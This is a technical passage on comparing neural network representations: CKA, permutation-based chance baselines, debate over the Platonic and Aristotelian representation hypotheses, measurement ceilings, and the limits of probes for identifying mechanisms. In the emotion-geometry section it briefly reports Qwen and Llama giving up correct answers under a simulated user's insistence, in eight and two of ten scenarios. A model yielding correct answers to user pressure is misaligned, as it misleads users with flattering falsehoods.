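Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers were independent random numbers, and reported the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. This maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting the score for each pair of layers before taking the maximum did not remove all of the inflation.

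### The permutation procedure

Formulas for chance levels depend on assumptions about the data and cover only some scores. Gröger and colleagues instead measure the chance level on the activations themselves, by shuffling the inputs of one network. The steps for a single pair of layers or heads are as follows.

1. Compute the score s_obs with the rows of X and Y correctly matched.
2. Put the rows of Y in random order and compute the score again. Do this K times, with a fresh order each time. Gröger and colleagues recommend a K of at least 200.
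3. Compute the p-value:

   p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ s_obs) / (K + 1)

4. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s_obs, from lowest to highest. For a significance level α, the threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st score.
5. Compute the calibrated score, max(0, (s_obs − τ)/(1 − τ)), for a measure whose highest value is 1.

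If the networks are unrelated, the correct order is no different from a random one, so s_obs is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. The 1 in the numerator counts the correct order itself, so p can't be lower than 1/(K + 1). The calibrated score is 0 for any raw score at or below the threshold, and a perfect match still scores 1. For example, a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.15 becomes 0.29.

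When the reported score is a maximum, every shuffle has to repeat the search. The researcher applies one random order to every layer of the second network, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and keeps the highest. Comparing the observed maximum with the K shuffled maxima gives the p-value and threshold. Using the same order for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers, so the shuffled search has the same effective number of comparisons as the real one.

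The guarantee holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, and tokens from the same passage are not. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data, such as moving whole groups of inputs together. For keys, one could swap whole passages of equal length. Each token would still be paired with a token at the same position, so the baseline would include any similarity that comes from position alone.

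*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, avoids shuffling the individual entries of a similarity table because doing so destroys the table's structure and makes the baseline implausibly easy to beat.

### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. Part of their evidence was that vision and language models became more similar as the language models improved. But better models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties raise the similarity scores that chance alone produces.

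Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with their calibration. They ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through 17 vision models and the matching captions through 12 language models. For each of the 204 model pairs, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
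|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods (which inputs are close to which), but found little evidence that networks converge on a common global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Calibration weakened the trend, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both the global and the local scores. A correlation of 0.45 is also not negligible, though it is imprecise because the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models.

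Gröger and colleagues also argue that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They base this on a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar. Its raw scores were near 1, but for most model pairs they were no higher than the shuffled scores. This shows that chance can produce a near-perfect score, but it is weak evidence about distances. If the measure treats almost every input as similar only to itself, it is unlikely to detect agreement between distances even where it exists.

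Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, dispute the explanation for why wider models have higher raw CKA. They argue that random matrices are a poor model of trained networks, and that wider networks score higher because they can store their features in more nearly perpendicular directions, with less interference. Across 30 models, the feature directions they extracted with sparse autoencoders were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the raw activations were not. However, the permutation procedure shuffles real activations and doesn't assume random matrices, so the chance level it measures is valid whichever explanation is right.

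### Replies to the Aristotelian view

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap is local and compares which inputs are related without comparing distances. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a global counterpart to neighbour overlap based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share, which by chance would be about 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

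On the same 204 model pairs, tree overlap remained significant after calibration and generally rose with model size. It correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.97. You and colleagues then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how well the two networks agreed on its length:

w = exp(−|log(D_X / D_Y)| / t)

D_X and D_Y are the two distances, each divided by its network's 90th-percentile distance, and t sets the tolerance. If D_X and D_Y differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01.

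| Tolerance t | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues conclude that relations among inputs converge at both scales, while distances converge much more weakly. They acknowledge that some of the decline in the table is automatic, because a smaller t penalises any mismatch more. The first row suggests that distances between shared neighbours typically differed by roughly 15% to 20%, which is fairly good agreement for a vision model and a language model. The better evidence for their conclusion is that similarity also rose less with model size as the tolerance became stricter.

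Shi and colleagues replied to both papers in October. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. On the vision–language pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The two networks shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number rises with model size. Spanning trees therefore provide only weak evidence for global convergence.

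Shi and colleagues object to Gröger and colleagues' use of the maximum over layers. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the highest shuffled score tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best. For example, if a pair of small models has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of large models has a maximum of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.25, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.13, so calibration reverses the order. For the first LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

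Unbiased CKA already has a chance level of zero, and by Shi and colleagues' formula, its shuffled scores for 1,024 inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.0014. Subtracting such a small threshold should hardly affect a trend, so the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 needs another explanation.

Neighbour overlap between models also depends on the size of the test set, n. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that overlap between vision and language models fell as much as 50-fold on larger sets, but at most twofold between two models of the same kind. With k fixed, adding inputs brings each input's nearest neighbours closer, so the score depends on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to n. Chance overlap also falls as n grows, so a lower raw score on a larger set can still be further above chance, and interpreting a score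 requires knowing both k and n.

### What each baseline holds fixed

Shuffled inputs are only one possible baseline. Each alternative keeps some sources of similarity and removes others.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Each network's activations | The match between inputs |
| Untrained networks | The inputs and the architecture | Everything learned in training |
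| Random rotations | Lengths and angles within each network | Any relation between the two networks' axes |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the type of probe | The link between activations and the property |

A random rotation is a useful baseline for comparing directions without alignment, as when McCann matched dictionary columns between seeds. It is useless for CKA, neighbour overlap or RSA with ordinary distances, because rotation doesn't change those scores. Shuffled labels can serve as a baseline for probes, but the control tasks described earlier are usually a stricter test.

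The most important difference is between the shuffled-input and untrained-network baselines. Shuffling also destroys any resemblance that comes from the text and the architecture, so a score above the shuffled baseline doesn't show that training contributed anything.

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) measured the size of this effect in *To Align or Not To Align*, which introduces COMPASS, a method for predicting which pretrained models will combine well. They gave each model three sets of random weights and compared the untrained copies on 1,024 image–caption pairs, using ten nearest neighbours and the best-matching layers. Chance overlap would be about 0.01.

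| Networks compared | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same architecture family | 0.72 to 0.89 (average 0.83) | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Untrained, different families | about 0.54 | about 0.35 |
| Trained and untrained | 0.09 to 0.28 (average 0.19) | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Two untrained vision networks can share more than four-fifths of their neighbours. Choosing the best layers probably contributes to this, since the input has undergone little processing in the early layers.

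An earlier simulation seems to contradict this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero, probably because the inputs had no structure to preserve. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are all about equally far apart, whereas some photographs and sentences are much more alike than others.

The 0.19 overlap between trained and untrained networks is a more useful reference than 0.83 for comparing two trained networks, because it estimates how much of a trained network's neighbourhood structure the inputs and architecture can account for. This low overlap shows that training replaces most of the initial neighbourhoods. Two trained networks could therefore overlap at 0.5 and still share a great deal that they learned, so it would be wrong to subtract 0.83 from their overlap.

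The right reference also depends on the layer and the score. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that the first layer of a trained image network can have a CKA of nearly 1 with the same layer before training, whereas earlier work found a value slightly above 0.8. So even a CKA of 0.9 between the first layers of two trained networks may not be a result of training.

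Another option is to remove the similarity between inputs before comparing networks. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) uses regression to do this for CKA. In networks trained from different initial weights, the corrected score still matched each layer with the same layer in the other network, so input similarity alone did not produce that match.

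## What similarity above chance implies

A similarity score above its null baseline means different things depending on whether the researcher aligned the two networks first. If their raw coordinates match better than chance, something has caused the networks to share coordinates. If the networks match only after alignment, they respond to the same inputs in related ways, whatever coordinates they use.

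### Similarity before alignment

Suppose the key at "Sally" points in nearly the same direction in two networks, and nobody has fitted a map between them. A head can do the same job in many coordinate systems, so two unrelated training runs should rarely arrive at the same one. The most likely explanation is that the networks have a common origin. Two models fine-tuned from one base model start with identical keys, and fine-tuning may not move them far. Shared embeddings can have a similar effect, because every layer has to work with the embeddings' directions.

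McCann's toy networks give an idea of how much shared embeddings matter. Even after alignment, the largest mean squared difference between corresponding weights was about 7.5 for independently trained seeds. It fell to about 0.5 when the later seeds used the first seed's frozen input and output weights. Part of this fall may be automatic, since the measure takes the largest difference and the frozen weights match by construction.

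Networks without a common origin can also agree slightly on their axes, because training favours some rotations of the residual stream over others. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and some operations inside a transformer act on one coordinate at a time. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the same axes recur across models. They ran 627 sentences through Pythia-160M and 12 other models, including a Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another that correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after rotating one model's activations at random.

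The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones, so most of the score does not depend on which axes are used. Both models' activations vary with the same sentences, so some axis in one model will always track an axis in the other fairly well, even after rotation. Only the remaining 0.02 is evidence of common axes. The original axes also tracked fMRI responses in people reading the same sentences slightly better than rotated axes did (0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment, 0.071 against 0.052 in another). Brains and language models share no starting weights, so training may tend to align axes with features of language. These results are for hidden states, and the axes of keys may behave differently.

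A high score before alignment is a good reason to try a probe or steering vector from one network directly on the other. But the above-chance similarity that de Varda and colleagues found wouldn't justify this, because their procedure can pair coordinate 5 in one model with coordinate 90 in the other. A high score also doesn't show that training taught the networks the same thing, since two untrained copies with the same initial weights would match perfectly. A score at chance is equally weak evidence that the networks have nothing in common, because a rotation is enough to produce it.

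### Similarity after alignment

When a researcher has fitted a map between two networks, or used a measure that ignores rotation, a score above chance shows that one network's responses to a set of inputs help to predict the other's. For example, if the first network's keys for "Sally" and "Bob" are closer to each other than to the key for "waved", the same is likely to be true in the second. This supports the claim that the networks share some information, but it isn't evidence about whether they use the same coordinates. Researchers still need a probe to establish which property the networks share, and they need the map to use that probe on the other network.

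*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) separates the two kinds of similarity in a simplified model of two languages with the same hidden hierarchy. The shared hierarchy was enough to give the two languages' representations similar geometry, but aligning their coordinates also required an explicit link between the languages in training. The test for alignment was whether a linear probe trained to read a hidden variable from one language's representations also worked on the other's without refitting. The degree of alignment depended on the amount of training data and on how often the text switched between languages.

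### Why shuffled inputs are easy to beat

A shuffled-input baseline tests whether two networks' activations are statistically independent. Networks that read the same text almost never are, so similarity above this baseline only rules out a possibility that was already unlikely. For example, one network might record only the length of each word and another only how common it is. Common words tend to be short, so with enough words the similarity will be higher when the inputs are matched than when they are shuffled, even though the networks record different properties.

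A more demanding baseline keeps one suspected cause of the resemblance and randomises the rest. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared the six directions in each model along which a small change to the final activation most alters the next-token probabilities. Between model families, these directions overlapped by 0.698, and shuffling the words reduced the overlap to 0.025. But some words' probabilities shift far more than others', and models largely agree on which ones. When Picozzi kept the size of each word's shift and randomised only its direction, the baseline rose to 0.636. The excess over chance therefore fell from 0.673 to about 0.06, which is 9% of the raw overlap.

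### Significance and size

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and a value at least that far from zero would occur by chance about once in 700 comparisons. But only 0.25% (0.05²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other. In a head with 64 dimensions, the same cosine would mean the same overlap but would be only 0.4 standard deviations from zero, too few to rule out chance.

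De Varda and colleagues found a gap of 0.02, with a p-value of 0.0005. This is the lowest value their test can give for 12 pairs, and it means only that all 12 gaps had the same sign. The pairs are not independent, because they all include Pythia-160M.

Dividing a score by its chance level can also exaggerate its size. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five models and found that two models agreed on which other text was nearest to a given one 32% of the time on one set of texts and 41% on another. These rates are about 50 and 65 times chance, but the models still disagreed about most texts. Similarly, matches between same-numbered heads in Kvedaras and Rasymas's study were nearly twice as common as chance predicts but still a minority of all matches.

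### Sources of resemblance

Even a large and significant similarity score does not identify the cause of the similarity. The table lists five common causes, each with a control that would remove it.

| Source | Why it makes networks look alike | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Texts with words in common look similar to almost any network | Use texts without common words, or adjust for similarity in wording |
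| Token frequency | Networks treat common and rare tokens differently | Match tokens for frequency, or preserve frequency in the baseline |
| Training data | Networks can learn the same peculiarities from the same documents | Train the networks on separate data |
| Architecture | The design shapes activations even before training | Use untrained copies as the baseline, or compare different designs |
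| Task | Giving the same answers may require the same distinctions | Train the same design on a different task |

Whether to remove a source of similarity depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether solving the same task makes networks similar should remove the first four sources but keep the shared task.

Many comparisons leave several possible sources of similarity uncontrolled. *NinaXander* (2026) reports a correspondence of 0.901 between layers of models from different families, but the models had the same tokenizer, width, depth and input. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) addresses training data more directly by comparing models that were each trained on one language and varying their data across four controlled tiers.

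### Five architectures

Gabriel and colleagues compared four transformers from different organisations with Mamba, a state-space model, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of attending to it. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each text. They left code and non-English texts out of the main comparison. They compared the models by representational similarity analysis (RSA), using cosine distances between texts.

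| Depth | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 0.90 and 0.93 on the two sets |
| Middle of the network | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| Final layer | 0.64 and 0.65 on the two sets |

Agreement was significant at every depth, but the highest score, 0.90 at the embedding layer, is the least informative. Two texts that share many words have similar averages at that layer in any model, and Gabriel and colleagues attribute the score to this overlap. They also checked whether text length or rare words could explain the agreement at the final layer. Distances based on either correlated with a model's own distances at less than 0.10 for four models and at most 0.18 for the fifth, so neither can explain much of the agreement. The check does not cover word overlap, which may still contribute at the final layer.

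One of Gabriel and colleagues' early results failed a stricter test. The texts fell into ten categories, such as questions and emotional passages, and agreement between the models on which categories were similar was 0.914. Most of this agreement came from code and foreign-language text, which every model places far from everything else. Without those two categories, agreement fell to 0.808. Grouping the remaining texts at random gave an average of 0.627, because even random groups differ in word length and rarity, and those differences affect the models in similar ways. The real categories scored higher than only 95.2% of the random groupings, so they did not rely on this result.

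They also built a common space by rotating all five models towards their average. Pythia got neighbouring questions in this space either both right or both wrong 89.6% of the time, against 50% for shuffled labels. A space that only separated arithmetic from factual questions would also produce a high figure, because Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly. Among the factual questions alone, the figures were 83.3% and 77.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. With only three wrong answers, this test could not have detected a modest effect.

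### Emotion geometry

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found even stronger agreement on a narrower subject. Each model read short passages about 21 emotional states, including a neutral one. Jeong averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the overall average, and calculated the cosines between emotions. Jeong then compared these cosines across models. Among chat-tuned models from five families, the rank correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83.

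Jeong offers three explanations that the data cannot separate. Learning to predict text may lead to this arrangement of emotions, the models may have inherited it from overlapping training data, or the arrangement may reflect how human language describes emotion. Testing models trained on separate data, on languages other than English or on synthetic text could help distinguish these explanations. Word overlap could also explain the similarity, because every model read the same passages, and passages about similar emotions probably use similar words.

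The agreement is also weak evidence of similar behaviour. The geometry of emotions in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 agreed at 0.81, but when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two.

### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Picozzi avoids the problem of internal coordinates by comparing next-token probabilities. For contexts i and j, the distance within one model is

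dᵢⱼ = 2 arccos Σₐ √(pᵢ(a) pⱼ(a))

where pᵢ(a) is the probability of token a after context i. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and π if they have no possible tokens in common. Agreement between two models is again their RSA score, and they need not have the same tokenizer.

Across ten models, including transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks, Picozzi found an average agreement of 0.88 on 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. For cosine distances between activations, agreement was 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last. Unlike Gabriel and colleagues, Picozzi found no rise towards the end of the network, so how agreement varies with depth may depend on the models, the texts and how researchers summarise the activations.

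The outputs agree closely partly because the models predict accurately. For a closely related distance, Picozzi proves that the average squared difference between two models' distances is at most 4(ε₁ + ε₂), where each ε is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and one model's predictions. Two models that predict the same language almost perfectly must therefore have almost the same output geometry.

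Activations have no such guarantee. Picozzi constructs two networks with identical outputs whose hidden-layer similarities correlate at −0.21. The outputs of trained networks therefore don't explain the observed 0.62 on their own. Some of the gap between 0.62 and 0.88 may still come from the choice of coordinates, because stretching the activations changes their cosines but not the outputs.

Picozzi also tested several possible sources of the resemblance. Adjusting for similar spelling, or for the predictions of a simple model based on short word sequences, left at least 98% of the output agreement. If shared training data caused the agreement between two models, a third model trained on the same data should account for more of it than one trained on other data. It accounted for 27 percentage points more on prompts built from templates, but only 3 points more on natural text, with an interval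 that included zero.

To separate the effects of task and architecture, Picozzi trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages with equal token frequencies. Changing the language changed the output geometry almost exactly as much as the languages differed, whereas changing the architecture had almost no effect. But Picozzi compared only networks that predicted their language accurately, so their outputs had little room to differ across architectures. The experiment shows that the task determines the output geometry, but can't show whether the task also determines the keys.

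### Shared and unshared parts

Picozzi then split each model's output geometry into a consensus and a remainder. The consensus is the average of all the models' distance tables, after converting distances to ranks. The remainder is what is left of a model's table after regression on the consensus. To find out what each part contains, Picozzi described every prompt by its distances to 40 fixed anchor prompts and trained a linear probe to predict each prompt's topic from among eight.

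| What the probe used | Accuracy on held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| A model's own distances, tested on the same model | 0.724 |
| A model's own distances, tested on another model | 0.659 |
| The consensus alone | 0.700 |
| A model's remainder, tested on the same model | 0.407 |
| A model's remainder, tested on another model | 0.091 |
| Guessing | 0.125 |

The probe transfers between models with little loss and without a fitted map, because distances to the same anchors mean roughly the same thing in every model. It uses outputs, so the result is not evidence that a probe on keys would transfer. Each topic also had its own prompt templates, so the probe may have relied partly on the wording.

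The remainder contains information about the topic, since 0.407 is well above chance, but a probe trained on one model's remainder fails on another's. Much of this failure follows from the definition of the remainder, because regression on the consensus removes what the models have in common and should leave little to transfer. It can even push accuracy below chance, because where one model lies above the average, others must lie below it. Ten equally variable remainders would correlate with each other at about −0.11. The consensus result is more informative, since the consensus alone supports an accuracy of 0.70, nearly as high as a model's own distances.

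Picozzi calls the remainder the "residual", which is easily confused with residual similarity, the similarity left above a baseline after alignment and controls. A large residual similarity means that two networks are alike, whereas a large residual in Picozzi's sense means that a model differs from the others. (Neither has anything to do with the residual stream.)

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and expressed each network's final layer in the coordinates of every other network. After subtracting what was typical of the receiving network, they could still tell which network the layer came from in all 20 pairings. The p-value was 0.0083, or 1/120, the lowest possible with five networks. Truong and Phan stress that detecting such a difference doesn't show that it would survive in another network or affect that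 network's behaviour.

### Measurement ceilings

A modest score may be close to the highest that the measurements allow. Suppose that a researcher measures the similarities between emotions twice in each network, using different passages each time. If the two measurements agree at r₁ in the first network and r₂ in the second, and all errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

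If r₁ is 0.6 and r₂ is 0.7, the expected correlation between two networks with identical geometry is only 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.93.

Errors are not independent if both networks process the same unrepresentative passages. Picozzi derives an exact formula that accounts for correlated errors. In a simple case, both networks have the same true geometry with variance v, each adds errors with variance e, and the errors have correlation γ. The observed correlation is then (v + γe)/(v + e). With v = 0.6 and e = 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 if the errors are independent and 0.8 if they have correlation 0.5. Using the same inputs for both networks can therefore raise a score above the supposed ceiling.

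Jeong's results show how much differences in method can limit the similarity that studies find, even within one model. Measuring emotions from text that a model generates, rather than text it reads, gave geometries that correlated with the original ones at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Storing the weights at lower precision gave correlations of 0.22 and 0.53, and changing details such as the prompts and the layer gave 0.02 and 0.03. The paper defines one of the conditions inconsistently, so the low agreement is more certain than the cause of each drop. Different models measured with the same procedure agreed far better, with scores of 0.74 to 0.92, but the procedure itself may contribute to that agreement.

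A low score may also reflect an unreliable measurement. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at about 0.2 with every other model, including its own chat-tuned version. Its activations for unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, which leaves very little variation for cosines to measure. Jeong therefore treats the model's scores as unreliable and not as evidence that the model represents emotions differently.

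In de Varda and colleagues' comparison of axes, two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds agreed at 0.30, so the average of 0.27 across all pairs is not far below what training the same model again would give.

The gap between a similarity score and its ceiling can mislead when the ceiling comes from averaged data. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, compared brain recordings from 19 people who imagined different movements. The pattern of similarities between movements correlated at 0.181 on average between two people, and at 0.423 between one person and the average of everyone else, which served as the ceiling. Averaging reduces noise, so the ceiling would be higher even if everyone had the same underlying geometry. If the noise were also equal and independent across people, a correlation of 0.181 between individuals would give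 about 0.38 between one person and the average of 18 others. Most of the gap could therefore come from averaging, and Notaro and colleagues caution against reading it as a measure of real differences between people.

They also trained a network to make people's representations more similar, but agreement on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The gap between agreement and the ceiling shrank by 0.057, but only because the ceiling fell further, by 0.074.

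## Why shared information does not establish a shared mechanism

Suppose a passage of ten different, randomly chosen tokens appears twice in a row, and an attention head has to supply the next token throughout the second copy. One head could match content, as an induction head does, by attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier appearance. Another head could ignore content and always attend nine places back. At position 14, the current token is the same as at position 4, so the first head attends to position 5. The second head also attends to position 5, because 14 − 9 = 5.

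On these sequences, the heads have the same attention pattern during the second copy and copy the same tokens. They behave differently only when the period changes.

| | Ten-token passage, head at position 14 | Twelve-token passage, head at position 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct next token | 5 | 5 |
| Content-matching head attends to | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed-distance head attends to | 5 | 7 |

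The two heads can even have identical keys. Let every key have a content part, which encodes the previous token, and a position part. The score is then

q · k = q_c · k_c + q_p · k_p

where the subscripts mark the two parts. In the first head q_p is zero, and in the second q_c is zero. A probe on the keys reads the previous token equally well from both heads, and a map between the two sets of keys fits perfectly. Only the queries differ. A probe on the queries might reveal this, but not if the second head's queries also carry the current token along a direction in which the keys never vary, which would only add a constant to each row of scores.

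The same problem affects the usual test for induction heads, which measures attention on repeated random sequences. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) reports that if the repeated passage always has the same length, a rule that copies from a fixed distance is right every time. The paper therefore draws the length at random from 24 to 48 tokens, so any one distance is right for only about one sequence in 25. It notes that a head with a fixed offset can still score highly on the standard measure of induction.

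Varying the period doesn't detect every positional method. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) constructs a transformer that encodes each token's distance from a marker and then attends to the token one step further from the corresponding marker in the source. This transformer never compares tokens, yet it would still work on a longer passage. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) tests position against content more directly, by comparing a head's attention to a token that follows the right words in the wrong position with its attention to a token in the right position after the wrong words.

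### Training can produce either head

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a similar ambiguity in trained networks. Each training sequence had ℓ random tokens, a trigger token, an output token, another ℓ random tokens and the trigger again. The network had to produce the output token. It could find the token after the first trigger, or it could use position alone, since the output token was always in the middle of the sequence. Both methods are perfect on the training data, but only the first works when the two random stretches differ in length.

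For a simplified one-layer network, Kawata and colleagues show that the first training step strengthens both methods at once. The balance between them depends on

R = max(p_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(p_ℓ / ℓ)

where p_ℓ is the probability of length ℓ, and the maximum and the sum run over all lengths in the data. If every sequence has the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally likely, R is about 0.27. Each length strengthens a different positional link (from position 9 to 5, or from 11 to 6), but all lengths strengthen the same content link. A low R therefore favours content matching. Having more trigger tokens makes content matching harder to learn, because each trigger needs its own link.

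A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed a similar but less sharp transition. The amount of training data can also change the mechanism. In the simplified attention model of *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning* (2024), a content-based mechanism replaces a positional one as training data increases. Two networks with the same design could therefore rely on different mechanisms, or on different mixtures of the two, without showing any difference on familiar text.

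### Available information and used information

A probe shows only which properties are available in a network's activations, but identifying a mechanism also requires knowing which of them later steps use and how. Networks usually carry much more information than any one output needs, so the same available properties are compatible with many mechanisms.

Baker and colleagues ask whether information is usable, whether the system uses it, and whether it is useful for the system's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze may have easily decodable information about wall texture that doesn't help it find the food. Information about the previous token in the fixed-distance head's keys is both usable and useful but plays no causal role.

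Researchers raised this objection to probing early on. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues reported that networks can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes a test from the same year, in which Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the direction that encodes a property, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

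Current language models show the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether four models linearly encode the broader category something belongs to, and whether the directions that encode it also control the models' word predictions. Accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both tests, but Qwen3 14B often combined reasonable accuracy with weak control. This is good evidence that Qwen's predictions depend little on those directions, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on the hierarchy, because the model might use the same information along other directions.

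Probes can detect information that a model does not use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both errors in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

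A probe can also decode information that makes up very little of an activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines a speech model trained to identify speakers. Probes could decode speech sounds from its top layers, but those sounds explained hardly any of the variation there. The model may still use the sounds, but the result shows that two networks can both pass a probe test even if the property accounts for very different shares of their activity.

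### Linear networks that fit well but compute different things

Networks with two linear layers are the simplest in which the same function can have different hidden representations. They compute ŷ = W₂W₁x, with hidden activations h = W₁x. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task in such a network. In some solutions, the hidden layer also carries parts of the input that the task doesn't need, and W₂ ignores or cancels them. Solutions that keep the weights or activations as small as possible retain only what the task needs.

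Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among solutions of the same type, repeated this ten times, and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. R² was slightly higher on average when the two networks computed the same function, but the type of solution mattered more. Networks that retained irrelevant input predicted other networks well, even those that computed a different function. R² was lowest when a network that did not retain irrelevant input was used to predict one that did, even if both computed the same function.

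A small example shows why. Let the input be two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance.

| Network | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, x₂) | x₁ |
| B | (x₁, x₂) | x₂ |
| C | x₁ | x₁ |

The regression measures how much information about the input two hidden layers share, which need not be the information that affects the output. B's hidden layer predicts A's perfectly, although the two networks' outputs are unrelated. C produces the same outputs as A, but its hidden layer predicts only half the variance in A's.

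Networks trained in the ordinary way may be easier to compare than these, because ordinary training doesn't pick solutions at random. Braun and colleagues prove that in the networks least sensitive to random errors in their weights, the task determines how similarly the network represents different inputs. Training methods that favour small weights may lead to networks of this kind.

This freedom extends to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues took a network that recognised handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until they resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. This shows how little a network's answers constrain its hidden layer. Because the rearrangement took deliberate optimisation, it does not show how much independently trained networks differ.

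### Matched scores with a different internal organisation

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and changed the organisation of some of them by adding a loss that pushed neurons preferring the same digit to respond alike. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The study then compared both groups with ordinarily trained networks, using 20 seeds for each. To measure neuron organisation, it treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds of points.

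| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The first three scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but the last two did. Estimates of how much each neuron contributed to an answer also overlapped less between digits in the networks with the extra loss (0.407 against 0.463). These differences support the claim that matched similarity scores can hide a change in organisation, but they are too small to support the paper's description of the internal architectures as fundamentally different. The paper does not claim that its measure identifies causal circuits.

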